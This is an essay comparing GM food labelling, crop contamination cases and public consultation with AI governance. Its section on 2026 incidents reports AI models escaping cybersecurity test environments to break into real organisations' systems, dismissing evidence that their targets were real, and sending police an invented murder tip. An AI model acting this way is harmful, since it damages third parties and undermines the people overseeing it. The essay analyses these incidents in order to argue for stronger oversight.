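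Vermont's law lasted four weeks, until President Obama signed a federal labelling law on 29 July that overrode it. Even during those four weeks, many GM products carried no label, because Vermont gave shops six months to sell old stock and gave manufacturers a year before anyone could sue them. But labels that companies had already printed stayed on the shelves for months afterwards.

### "Bioengineered" food and the QR code

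The federal law required the USDA to write a single national standard and barred states from having different ones. The USDA published its rules in December 2018, and they became mandatory in January 2022. Three of the department's choices made the label less useful to shoppers.

The US Department of Agriculture required manufacturers to call the food "bioengineered", though shoppers were more used to "genetically modified" or "GMO". It exempted refined ingredients if the modified DNA was no longer detectable, so oil from GM soybeans or sugar from GM beet could go without a label. It also let companies print a QR code instead of words, which meant shoppers had to scan each packet with a phone. Congress had ordered a study of this option, and the department concluded from it that the codes would not give people adequate access to the information while shopping. The department kept the codes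 because it believed the law left it no choice, but added a text-message option.

Grocers and campaign groups sued. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the word "bioengineered" as a reasonable choice but ruled against the department on the other two points. The law covers food that "contains" modified genetic material. Eichenberger, a research fellow at the National Agricultural Law Center, explains that the judges gave "contains" its ordinary meaning, so a food can contain something that a laboratory test fails to detect. The judges did not order labels on every refined food, because the law also lets the department decide how much GM material a food may contain before it needs a label.

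The Ninth Circuit directed the trial court to strike down the rules on QR codes and text messages but let it decide the remedy for refined foods, according to DTN's *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028* (2026). On 3 August 2026 the trial court cancelled all three provisions, effective 1 January 2028. If the department has not replaced them by then, a QR code alone will no longer be enough, and the exemption for undetectable material will end, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). The department told the court it expected to finish a new rule by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline*. As of late August, it had not sent a draft for White House review. Agri-Pulse's *USDA's decade-long struggle on GMO labeling lands in Trump administration's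 lap* reports that the department plans to require the symbol or the approved words beside any digital link.

By 2028, Americans will have waited more than eleven years since the federal law for a label they can read without a phone. In the meantime, a company could comply fully without informing most of its customers.

### Labels and empty shelves in Europe

Since 2004, EU law has required a label on food made from a GM crop, including soybean oil, whether or not any modified DNA survives in it. The law exempts accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient if the company took steps to avoid them. Like the American law, it also exempts meat, milk and eggs from animals given GM feed, which is how most of Europe's imported GM soya is used.

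Few Europeans see a GM label, because supermarkets and manufacturers changed their recipes instead of printing it. Thomas and colleagues cite research by Gruère, Carter and Farzin, who compared the EU with Canada and found that compulsory labels reduce choice where people already distrust the technology. A company that expects to lose customers replaces the GM ingredient, and a shopper who would have bought the cheaper GM version can no longer buy it.

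Labels did not drive GM food out of Europe. The EU first required them for GM soya and maize in September 1998, but the supermarket chain Iceland had announced its withdrawal of GM ingredients that March. Britain's GM tomato paste had sold well under a prominent label before any law required one, and the label had not changed when sales fell in the autumn of 1998. The news about GM food had changed, and the label allowed shoppers who now wanted to avoid it to identify the GM paste.

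Something similar happened on a small scale in America. Manufacturers preparing for Vermont's law replaced sugar from GM beet with cane sugar, which is not GM. Beet sugar then sold at a 13% discount, according to research by Carter and Schaefer described by Thomas and colleagues. The two sugars are chemically almost identical, so beet growers lost money over a difference consumers could not taste or measure. The growers later joined the *Natural Grocers* case to defend the exemption for refined foods.

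### How researchers isolated the effect of Vermont's law

Vermont's labeling law provides the best natural experiment on GM labels. Researchers measure how much opinion changed in Vermont after the law and subtract the change elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, is needed because opinion might have been changing everywhere.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, did this with 7,871 survey responses. They scored attitudes from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (most opposed or concerned), and found these averages:

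| | Before labels | After labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 3.854 | 3.617 | −0.237 |
| Rest of the United States | 3.229 | 3.273 | +0.044 |
| Gap between them | 0.625 | 0.344 | −0.281 |

If Vermont's score had changed by as much as the rest of the country's, it would have risen by 0.044 to 3.898. The actual score was 3.617, so the estimated effect of the labels is a fall of 0.281, or a little over a quarter of one step on the scale.

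The conclusion depends on the assumption that, without the law, attitudes in Vermont would have moved in parallel with attitudes elsewhere. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually check whether attitudes in the two groups moved together before the law.

### Did opposition really fall by 19%?

The figure most often quoted from Kolodinsky and Lusk is a 19% fall in opposition, much larger than the table suggests. It comes from a version of the calculation that gives Vermont and the rest of the country separate time trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, from 3.741 in March 2014 to 4.012 in March 2016. This version assumes that the rise would have continued without labels, and so estimates that they reduced opposition by 0.594. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided this by 3.077, the score their model predicted for Vermont after labelling,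 to get 19%. Dividing by the score the model implies without labels gives 16%. Neither percentage means much on a scale that starts at 1, because numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 would change both.

The result also depends heavily on a single survey, from March 2016. Opposition in Vermont was unusually high then, while Congress was fighting over the state's law, and it may simply have subsided when the fight ended. Vermont's average in March 2017, eight months after the law took effect, was 3.715, almost exactly what it had been in March 2014. The national average was 3.188 on both dates. A comparison of only those two surveys would show next to no effect.

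The two groups answered different questions. Interviewers telephoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed "the use of GMOs in the food supply". People elsewhere answered an online survey about how concerned they were that GM food would be a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any constant gap between answers to the two questions, but it does not help if events affect those answers differently. For example, someone who objects to Monsanto's patents may become more opposed to GMOs after a month of bad publicity without becoming more worried about the safety of their food.

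A second Vermont survey casts doubt on the idea that reading labels changed many minds. Kolodinsky, Morris and Pazuniak (2018), in *How consumers use mandatory genetic engineering (GE) labels*, found that nearly a third of 942 respondents had seen a GE label. About half of those who had seen one used it to act on a view they already held. Only 13% of them, or 4% of everyone surveyed, said it had influenced their preferences. To lower the state's average by 0.281, each person in that 4% would have had to move seven points on a scale where the largest possible move is four.

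The law could still have reassured people who never noticed a label. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give consumers a sense of control, and knowing that GM food must carry one might be enough to do so. They say their study cannot identify the reason for the change. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is one high reading in March 2016 and two lower ones afterwards.

### What Vermonters bought

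Sales records avoid the problem of mismatched questions. Thomas and colleagues compared weekly sales in Vermont shops with sales in Washington and Oregon, where voters had narrowly rejected labels. They chose Campbell's soup because they could be reasonably sure it carried a label. In July 2016, Vermont shops sold about 4% less of each GM-labelled soup than in the preceding five weeks, while shops in the other two states sold about 2% more. The difference-in-differences is therefore a fall of about 6%.

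The final version, *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), estimated the fall at 5.9%. Sales of food labelled "non-GMO" rose by 2.5% and sales of organic food by 1.7%. All three trends reversed after the repeal, and soup sales rose by 6%. According to Penn State's *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases*, Linlin Fan, one of the researchers, took this rise as a sign that people had grown more comfortable with GM food. But that interpretation is shaky, because the 2020 version of the study found that soup sales were still below their earlier level after the repeal.

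These figures cover one brand for four summer weeks. Campbell's was also adding labels nationwide, so shoppers in Washington and Oregon may have seen the same labels. If they did, the study measured the effect of Vermont's publicity about labels more than the effect of the labels themselves. This would explain why sales recovered when the law ended, even though the labels stayed on the cans.

Adalja and colleagues studied whether Vermonters changed which breakfast cereals they bought when the law took effect in July 2016. Because the big companies had announced national labels, the study compared Vermont with a "synthetic Vermont" built from the Maine counties with the most similar shopping patterns. It found no significant change in the market share of either GM or non-GMO cereals.

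Two problems weaken this finding. Adalja and colleagues relied on company announcements to decide which cereals carried labels, but when Thomas and colleagues visited shops, they found signs that Kellogg's had still not labelled its GM products by November 2018 and that General Mills did so inconsistently. If many boxes had no label, that would help explain why shoppers did not react. The estimate for the first three months is also too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one for soup.

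Adalja and colleagues have stronger evidence on the debate before the law. They followed 55 new cereals with the voluntary "Non-GMO Project Verified" label as they arrived in 9,590 shops. The cereals won a larger share of sales in places and months where more people searched Google for "GMO", and searches jumped whenever a state was considering a labelling law, whether or not the law passed. They estimate that the extra attention raised the average market share of 17 cereals launched during those peaks from 0.46% to 0.65%. Prices, the number of products on offer and searches made a year later did not explain the difference.

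After Vermont's House passed the bill in May 2013, the non-GMO share of cereal sales rose 1.55 percentage points more in Vermont than in synthetic Vermont. At the time, campaigners were holding local events and the state was asking residents to comment on the rules. Search data cannot fully separate the effect of publicity from the tastes of people who were already curious. Still, the pattern appeared in several states, and the study later passed peer review at the journal Marketing Science. The researchers attribute 36% of the growth in sales of new non-GMO products to increased awareness, according to *Do Consumers Care about GMO Labeling When Making Buying Decisions?* (2023), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

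### What can be concluded from Vermont

The results of the three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the studies measured different things. A person can tell an interviewer that she has become less opposed to GM food and still avoid a soup labelled as GM. Labels may also have put off a few shoppers for a few weeks while the law reassured others. Because the trial was so short and so many products were unlabelled, nobody can say much about how several years of clear labels would affect shoppers.

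The food companies' worst fears look exaggerated. The largest drop measured was about 6%, for one brand in one month, in a state where the subject was constantly in the news. Fan expects the national label to have a smaller effect, since it applies only above a 5% threshold and shoppers may have to scan a QR code to see it. The companies spent far more fighting labels than a drop like that would have cost them in Vermont, though they also worried about having to follow different rules in each state.

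Little evidence supports the claim that labels build trust. None of the studies measured whether Vermonters had become more willing to rely on food companies or regulators. The better argument for the labels is that many people who noticed them used them to buy what they already wanted, and a label that does this has worked whether sales go up or down.

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled products. Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019), in *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, asked 1,306 Americans whether they would buy strawberries, apples and potatoes at normal prices. People who had first seen produce labelled "Genetically Modified" were more willing to buy produce with no label, presumably because they took the missing label to mean that the food was not GM. That inference is only safe if the law has no large gaps, but under the federal rules an unlabelled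 bottle of oil may well come from GM soybeans.

### The EU's rules for AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between the company that develops an AI system and whoever uses it. The developer must ensure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. It must also mark the images, sound, video and text its system generates so that software can recognise them as artificial. An organisation that publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake of a real person, place or event, must visibly disclose that it is artificial. The same rule applies to AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest.

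Suppose a newspaper uses a chatbot to write a report on a local election. If nobody checks the text, the newspaper must tell readers that AI wrote it. If an editor reviews the report and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, it doesn't need a visible label, though the chatbot's developer must still mark the text in a machine-readable way. If the newspaper publishes an AI-generated video of the mayor conceding defeat, it must label the video even if an editor approved it. A private person who posts the same video for fun doesn't have to label it, because the law does not cover personal, non-professional use.

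These duties began on 2 August 2026. The amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk AI also gave systems already on the market by that date until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for developers to combine several methods, such as signed data attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content, because no single method was reliable enough. It also proposed a free tool for checking content and a common icon for deepfakes.

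A machine-readable mark on AI-generated content has the same weakness as a QR code on a cereal box, which is that few people will check it. Someone scrolling through videos will not run each one through a detector, just as a shopper will not scan every packet. The mark is useful to most people only if the apps they already use read it and display a visible label, but many websites strip the attached data when someone uploads a file. Text is harder to mark, since a user can often remove a watermark by having another program reword the text.

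The dispute over refined ingredients will probably return over AI labels too. A chatbot can write an essay that no detector can identify, just as GM soybeans can produce oil with no trace of their DNA. Food regulators can follow the paperwork from the farm to the bottle, but nobody keeps such records for a paragraph a student pastes into a document. A rule on AI text therefore has to depend largely on people's honesty or on the AI developer's logs.

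### How people react to AI labels

Disclosing the use of AI may reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who did not disclose it. Students' trust in a professor dropped by about 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Softer wording did not prevent the loss of trust, and neither did a reassurance that a human had checked the result. Schilke and Reimann argue that people see the use of AI as less legitimate because it departs from what they expect a professor or a designer to do.

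Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. A professor who uses AI therefore has a reason to disclose it if students are likely to find out, and a reason to stay silent otherwise. A voluntary label mostly penalises honest people. Making it compulsory would spread the loss of trust more fairly, but only if the authorities catch enough of the people who don't comply.

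A label that lowers trust does not necessarily protect people from manipulation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views shifted or how accurate they thought the message was.

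In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that American and British readers rated headlines as less accurate when the headlines were labeled "AI-generated", whether they were true or false and even when a human had written them. Readers seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole story without supervision.

These results are consistent if trust matters most where people cannot check something for themselves. A student has to rely on the professor's judgement of an essay, and a reader cannot tell from a headline whether the event took place. But readers can weigh the reasons in an argument about paying athletes, whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues also described the model as an expert, which may have led readers to take the label as a recommendation. All these experiments were brief, as was Vermont's law, and people may react differently once they see such labels every day.

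Yeh and colleagues' finding about unlabelled strawberries has a more worrying parallel in AI-generated content. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines makes people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Similarly, if most honest publishers label their AI-generated videos, viewers may come to assume that unlabelled videos are real, which would help anyone who leaves off the label to deceive them.

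### Labelling content and disclosing conduct

Labels are most useful when readers can act on them. Someone who learns that a video of the mayor is fake can ignore it. A job applicant who learns that an AI model rejected her can ask for a human to review her application, but only if the law gives her that right.

An "AI-generated" label also gives no information about the company behind the system. A careful developer and a reckless one would use the same label, just as "produced with genetic engineering" could appear on a crop that had been through years of review or on one whose developer had skipped the FDA's voluntary consultation. The PABE participants could not have learned from any food label who would benefit from GM crops or who would answer for mistakes.

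To answer the same questions about AI, a developer would have to disclose what its safety tests found, what went wrong after release, and which political campaigns it pays for. California's SB 53 requires some of this from the largest developers. Such disclosure is a separate duty from labelling content, and lawmakers should not accept one in place of the other. A developer might well prefer labelling, which takes little effort and doesn't reveal the developer's own decisions.

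Washington's case against the Grocery Manufacturers Association concerned the second kind of disclosure. State law allowed food companies to oppose labels but required them to do so under their own names. Campbell's went further in 2016, when it labelled its soup and publicly supported a national labelling law. If Schilke and Reimann's result holds for companies as well as for professors, an AI developer that reports its own accidents will lose some trust, but less than if a journalist or prosecutor uncovers them.

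## Accidental releases, and who answers for them

In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that taco shells on sale in American supermarkets contained GM maize the government had approved only for animals. Neither the company behind the seed nor any regulator had noticed. Companies have lost control of GM crops several times since. Investigators found no evidence that these accidents made anyone ill, but they cost farmers a lot of money, and some farmers waited years for compensation.

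AI developers also had a series of accidents in 2026, when models being tested broke into the computers of real organisations. At least two of those organisations learned of it only because the developer told them.

### How StarLink maize got into food

StarLink was a Bt maize sold by the Franco-German company Aventis. Its insecticide was the protein Cry9C, which breaks down slowly in the gut. Many food allergens do too, so the EPA could not rule out that some people would be allergic to it. In May 1998 the agency licensed StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses such as making ethanol, but not for human food. According to CBS News, it was the only GM product with a feed-only approval.

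This arrangement depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink apart from other maize. Growers were supposed to sell it only for feed or industrial use. The same rule applied to ordinary maize grown within 660 feet of it, because wind carries maize pollen. But grain elevators store loads from many farms together, and nobody can identify a StarLink kernel by eye. Some growers later said nobody had told them about the restriction. StarLink covered less than half a percent of American maize land in 2000, but CDC, the national public health agency, reported that nobody knew how much had entered the food supply.

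The campaigners, including Friends of the Earth, bought maize products in ordinary shops and paid an Iowa laboratory to test them for StarLink's DNA. Kraft, which sold the taco shells, recalled them four days after the announcement. Other companies then withdrew about 300 products, and Aventis and the federal government bought up the crop.

The EPA had imposed a rule without making sure that anyone could enforce it. Bucchini and Goldman (2002) argued in *StarLink Corn* that regulators should require valid tests for such proteins so that officials can check food already on the market.

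### The allergy investigation

After the recall, dozens of people told the FDA they had fallen ill after eating maize products. The FDA called in the CDC, which sent questionnaires to people with allergic symptoms and collected medical records. CDC's *Executive Summary* reports that 28 people had apparently had allergic reactions.

To find out whether Cry9C was the cause, the investigators looked for IgE, the type of antibody behind immediate allergic reactions. Someone allergic to Cry9C should normally have IgE that binds to it. According to CDC's *Research Protocol*, 17 of the people who had complained gave blood. Scientists examined it with a test the FDA had developed and found no evidence of an allergy to Cry9C.

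CDC's *Summary and Recommendations* adds that the agency could not completely rule out an allergic reaction, partly because people can have food allergies without detectable IgE. It also says that investigating after the event was hard, and recommends checking GM foods for allergens before people eat them.

In July 2001 the EPA's scientific advisers said nobody had proved StarLink safe as food, and they urged mandatory grain testing and a wider search for allergic reactions, according to an Associated Press story republished by GMWatch. The EPA then refused to allow even small traces of StarLink in food. In March it had already announced that it would no longer approve a crop for animal feed without also approving it for food.

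That change was sensible whether or not StarLink was harmful. The EPA had licensed the maize on a condition that ordinary grain handling made almost impossible to meet. If Cry9C had been a strong allergen, officials would have found out from the people who became ill.

### What StarLink cost

Most of the farmers who lost money had never planted StarLink. Foreign buyers wanted proof that American maize was free of it, and the price of all American maize fell. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that the contamination reduced the price by 6.8% for at least a year. They compared the price of maize with that of sorghum, another feed grain, because the two prices normally move together. In 2003 Aventis and its seed partners agreed to pay $110 million to farmers who had grown non-StarLink maize.

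Reuters reported in June 2001 that the CDC's findings had done little to reassure grain importers in Japan and South Korea, the two largest customers for American maize. Importers had good reason to keep avoiding StarLink whatever the blood tests showed, because it was still illegal in food.

### LibertyLink rice

When Bayer bought Aventis's crop business in 2002, it acquired LLRICE601, a LibertyLink rice engineered to survive the weedkiller glufosinate. Field trials had ended in 2001, and nobody had applied to sell it.

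In January 2006 an export customer of Riceland, a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas, found GM material in what should have been ordinary rice. Riceland tested more samples that spring and told Bayer in June. Bayer told the USDA on 31 July, and the department announced the contamination on 18 August, about seven months after the customer's discovery.

The USDA and the FDA saw no danger to health, since they had already reviewed the same added protein in other crops. But Europe was a large market for American long-grain rice and had not approved LLRICE601. The contamination shut down exports to Europe and cost American farmers up to $1 billion, according to a news report on official findings, republished by the Cornucopia Institute as *Auditors recommend agencies look into economic impacts*.

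In November 2006 the USDA approved LLRICE601 for growing, although Bayer had no plans to sell it. The scientific case for approval was reasonable because the department had already cleared two similar rices. But a farmer who had just lost his European customers could fairly ask why the rice had been restricted in the first place. The USDA investigated for more than a year, failed to establish how the rice had escaped, and did not penalise anyone.

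The farmers got compensation through the courts. In its first response to their lawsuits, Bayer attributed the contamination partly to an "act of God" and partly to the farmers themselves. After several juries sided with the farmers, Bayer agreed in July 2011, almost five years after the USDA's announcement, to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 rice growers in five states.

### Small fines and large settlements

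Regulators have been quicker to act when they found the problem themselves. In 2001 a Texas company, ProdiGene, tested maize engineered to produce a pharmaceutical protein in a Nebraska field. The next year, USDA inspectors found maize plants growing among soybeans in the same field. Some of this maize had gone into storage with about 500,000 bushels of soybeans, but the USDA held the soybeans before they reached food or feed. ProdiGene paid a $250,000 fine, agreed to cover about $3 million in clean-up costs, and had to post a $1 million bond against future violations.

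Bayer's settlement was as much as 3,000 times ProdiGene's fine. A company deciding how much to spend on keeping its trial crops separate would have had far more to fear from farmers' lawsuits than from the USDA. But farmers could sue only after the damage was done, whereas the inspectors in Nebraska prevented most of the damage there.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted six known unauthorised releases of GM crops into food, feed, or crops grown for either. Its 2008 review, summarised in SeedQuest's *U.S. GAO report on GM crops* (2008), found no evidence that any had harmed health but considered further releases likely. The releases caused controversy and financial harm, according to GAO (2008). Manitoba Co-operator's *U. S. watchdogs call for tighter GMO oversight* (2009) reported that other releases may have gone unnoticed.

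The auditors also wanted the agencies to keep monitoring GM crops after approving them. Mike Wach of the Biotechnology Industry Organization objected that years of safe cultivation had proved the original decisions correct. This is a fair defence of the approved crops, but it doesn't apply to LLRICE601, which no regulator had cleared when it was found in food. In 2016 GAO was still telling the USDA to find out more about the effects of unintended mixing.

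### Whether the accidents lowered confidence in regulators

There is little evidence on this. To measure the effect, a pollster would have had to ask Americans how far they trusted the EPA or the FDA before September 2000 and again afterwards. The CDC was looking for allergies and the GAO was examining how the agencies worked, so neither measured trust this way.

Other evidence is mixed. American farmers planted GM soybeans on 54% of the country's soybean land in 2000 and on 68% the next year, so StarLink did not stop them from buying GM seed. But buying it showed only that they accepted the seed, and a farmer could do that while thinking the EPA had been careless. Importers became more cautious, but they were protecting their sales and obeying their own countries' laws.

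StarLink also came too late to explain Europe's rejection of GM food, since British supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients by 1999. Participants in the PABE discussion groups had already told researchers that people do not fully follow even well-meant rules, and the StarLink recall gave people more reason to believe this, whatever a survey might have found.

### AI models that acted outside their tests

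To test whether a model could help criminals break into computers, developers give it practice targets in an environment that is supposed to be sealed. They often switch off the model's usual safeguards for this. These tests resemble field trials of an unapproved crop, and several failed in the same way.

OpenAI's agents escaped from one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems, a breach OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. A later lawsuit, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), gives a timeline that draws on reports by OpenAI and METR. According to the lawsuit, agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 10 and 11 July. If the plaintiff's dates are right, OpenAI had a warning several days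 before the break-in and went on testing.

Anthropic looked for similar cases only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular.

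Anthropic told the public about these incidents within a week of starting to look. But the earliest happened in April, so for about three months nobody knew anything was wrong.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The staff then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

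Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself in public, but for several weeks the only detailed explanation was the earlier one, which was more favourable to the company and which no outsider could check.

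On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. In one, on 18 July, a Claude model that was trying out tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) put the delay at two months. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

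Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

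The known harm was to computer systems, data and the people who had to repair them. As with StarLink, the effect on public confidence is unclear. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too quickly barely changed between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, although most of the disclosures came between the two. But neither question was about accidents, and people may have lost confidence in the developers without changing their minds about speed.

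### The official inquiries

American officials have had to rely on laws that were not written for escaped AI agents. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also plans to make executives testify.

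The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, which is poorly suited to these incidents. Hugging Face was harmed, but not as a customer misled by an advertisement. The agency may find it easier to show that a company exaggerated its safety measures than to establish how carefully the company should have run the test.

The European Commission has a law made for AI, the AI Act, but it is unclear whether it applies. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, but it exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic handed over voluntarily insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported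 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their replies. The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January.

The law on GM crops has no such gap. The USDA regulated LLRICE601 from its first field trial, even though nobody ever tried to sell it. The department used its powers poorly, but nobody disputed that it had them. If the research exemption does cover tests like these, the EU should narrow it.

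### Who pays

Since January 2026, a developer sued in California cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out the AI equivalent of Bayer's "act of God" argument. A legal non-profit relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Axios). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

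Another difficulty is that the non-profit was not the victim, so it has to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny reports that the non-profit cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. Hugging Face had not sued.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can act without waiting for a victim. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, likening its conduct to a public nuisance. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to change the company's practices and take the money it made from the riskiest parts of its business. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out although other leading AI companies had faced similar problems. The other incidents support that, but they are a better reason to sue more companies than to drop this case.

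### Which practices carry over to AI

The EPA stopped issuing approvals that relied on a separation nobody could verify. An AI developer should likewise verify that a model is isolated before testing it without safeguards. Telling the model that it has no internet access is no more reliable than telling a farmer to sell a crop only for feed. Someone should try to break out of the test environment before the model starts, and try again whenever the setup changes. Hiring an outside firm isn't enough, since Anthropic and Irregular each failed to notice the open connection. If a test needs the live internet, as the British institute's did, staff should treat the test as a release, limit what the model may access and monitor it while it runs.

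Outsiders will find it harder to detect AI incidents than to detect StarLink, which campaigners found by buying taco shells and having them tested in a laboratory. They have no similar access to a developer's internal records, and a company that a model has broken into may not notice or may not know whose model it was. An outside evaluator or regulator therefore needs a standing right to examine the developer's records. The fourth Anthropic incident supports this, because it came to light only when staff were preparing records for METR.

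The law should also require developers to tell the affected organisations at once, without waiting for a full explanation. The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would not be enough, because the act counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, which would probably exclude most of the 2026 break-ins. The law must also require developers to monitor for incidents, because a deadline that starts on discovery does nothing about the months before anyone looks.

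Liability worked for the rice farmers because thousands of them lost money in the same way and could sue together. The victims of an AI accident may be a handful of companies with little in common, some of which do business with the developer and would rather not fight it in court. Lawmakers could follow the precedent of ProdiGene's bond and require developers to pay into a fund before they run dangerous tests. A small company whose systems were damaged by a model could then claim its repair costs from the fund without suing.

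## Asking the public before deciding

Labels, published studies and compensation all concern a product that someone has already decided to make. Participants in the PABE discussion groups also wanted to know who had made that decision and why. Denmark asked a panel of citizens about gene technology in 1987, when there were hardly any products. Britain held a national debate on GM crops in 2003, after supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients and protesters had attacked field trials. Switzerland held a binding vote in 2005.

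People who took part in public consultations on agricultural biotechnology generally liked being asked, but it is much less clear that asking them raised trust in governments or companies. AI developers have begun to consult the public too, mostly without promising to act on the answers.

### The Danish consensus conference

In 1986 Denmark passed a law that virtually banned the release of GM organisms. According to Toft (1996), the law could not create public trust by itself, so Parliament also paid for a campaign from 1987 to 1990 to teach people about gene technology. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that assessed new technologies, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture.

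A consensus conference brings together about 15 ordinary people to question experts and write advice for Parliament. The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* describes the method as the Board later practised it. The Board advertises in newspapers or writes to about 2,000 people chosen at random, and volunteers send a letter about themselves. The Board gets 100 to 200 replies and picks a panel of people who vary in age, job and education and have no special knowledge of the subject. A steering committee oversees the process and might include a scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a campaign group.

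The panel first meets for two weekends to read background papers and write the questions that the conference will answer. Its members also help to choose the experts, according to the Board's account, which the Co-Intelligence Institute republished as *Consensus Conference*. The conference is open to the public and lasts three or four days. The experts answer the panel's questions on the first day, and the panel cross-examines them on the second. The panel then writes its report alone, looking for wording that everyone accepts and noting any remaining disagreements. The experts may correct factual errors but may not change the panel's opinions. On the last day the panel presents the report to the press.

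After the 1987 conference, Parliament decided not to fund work on GM animals in its first biotechnology research programme. A panel that considered GM animals in 1992 worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects and that altered animals might displace wild species. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping GM cows in a fenced field.

The Wilson Center cites a 1991 European Commission study which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies. The conferences may have helped, but Denmark also had a strict law, an information campaign and more than 600 subsidised local debates, and the study could not separate their effects. Danes may have supported the policy because it was strict. Their government was one of the five that blocked new GM approvals in 1999, so early consultation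 did not lead Denmark to welcome GM crops.

### Asking too late in France

In 1987 people could still influence what gene technology would be used for. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, point out that most of the countries that copied the consensus conference did so much later. Between 1996 and 1999, eight countries held their first one on GM food, which was already on the world market. Marris and Joly conclude that governments were mainly looking for a way out of a public dispute.

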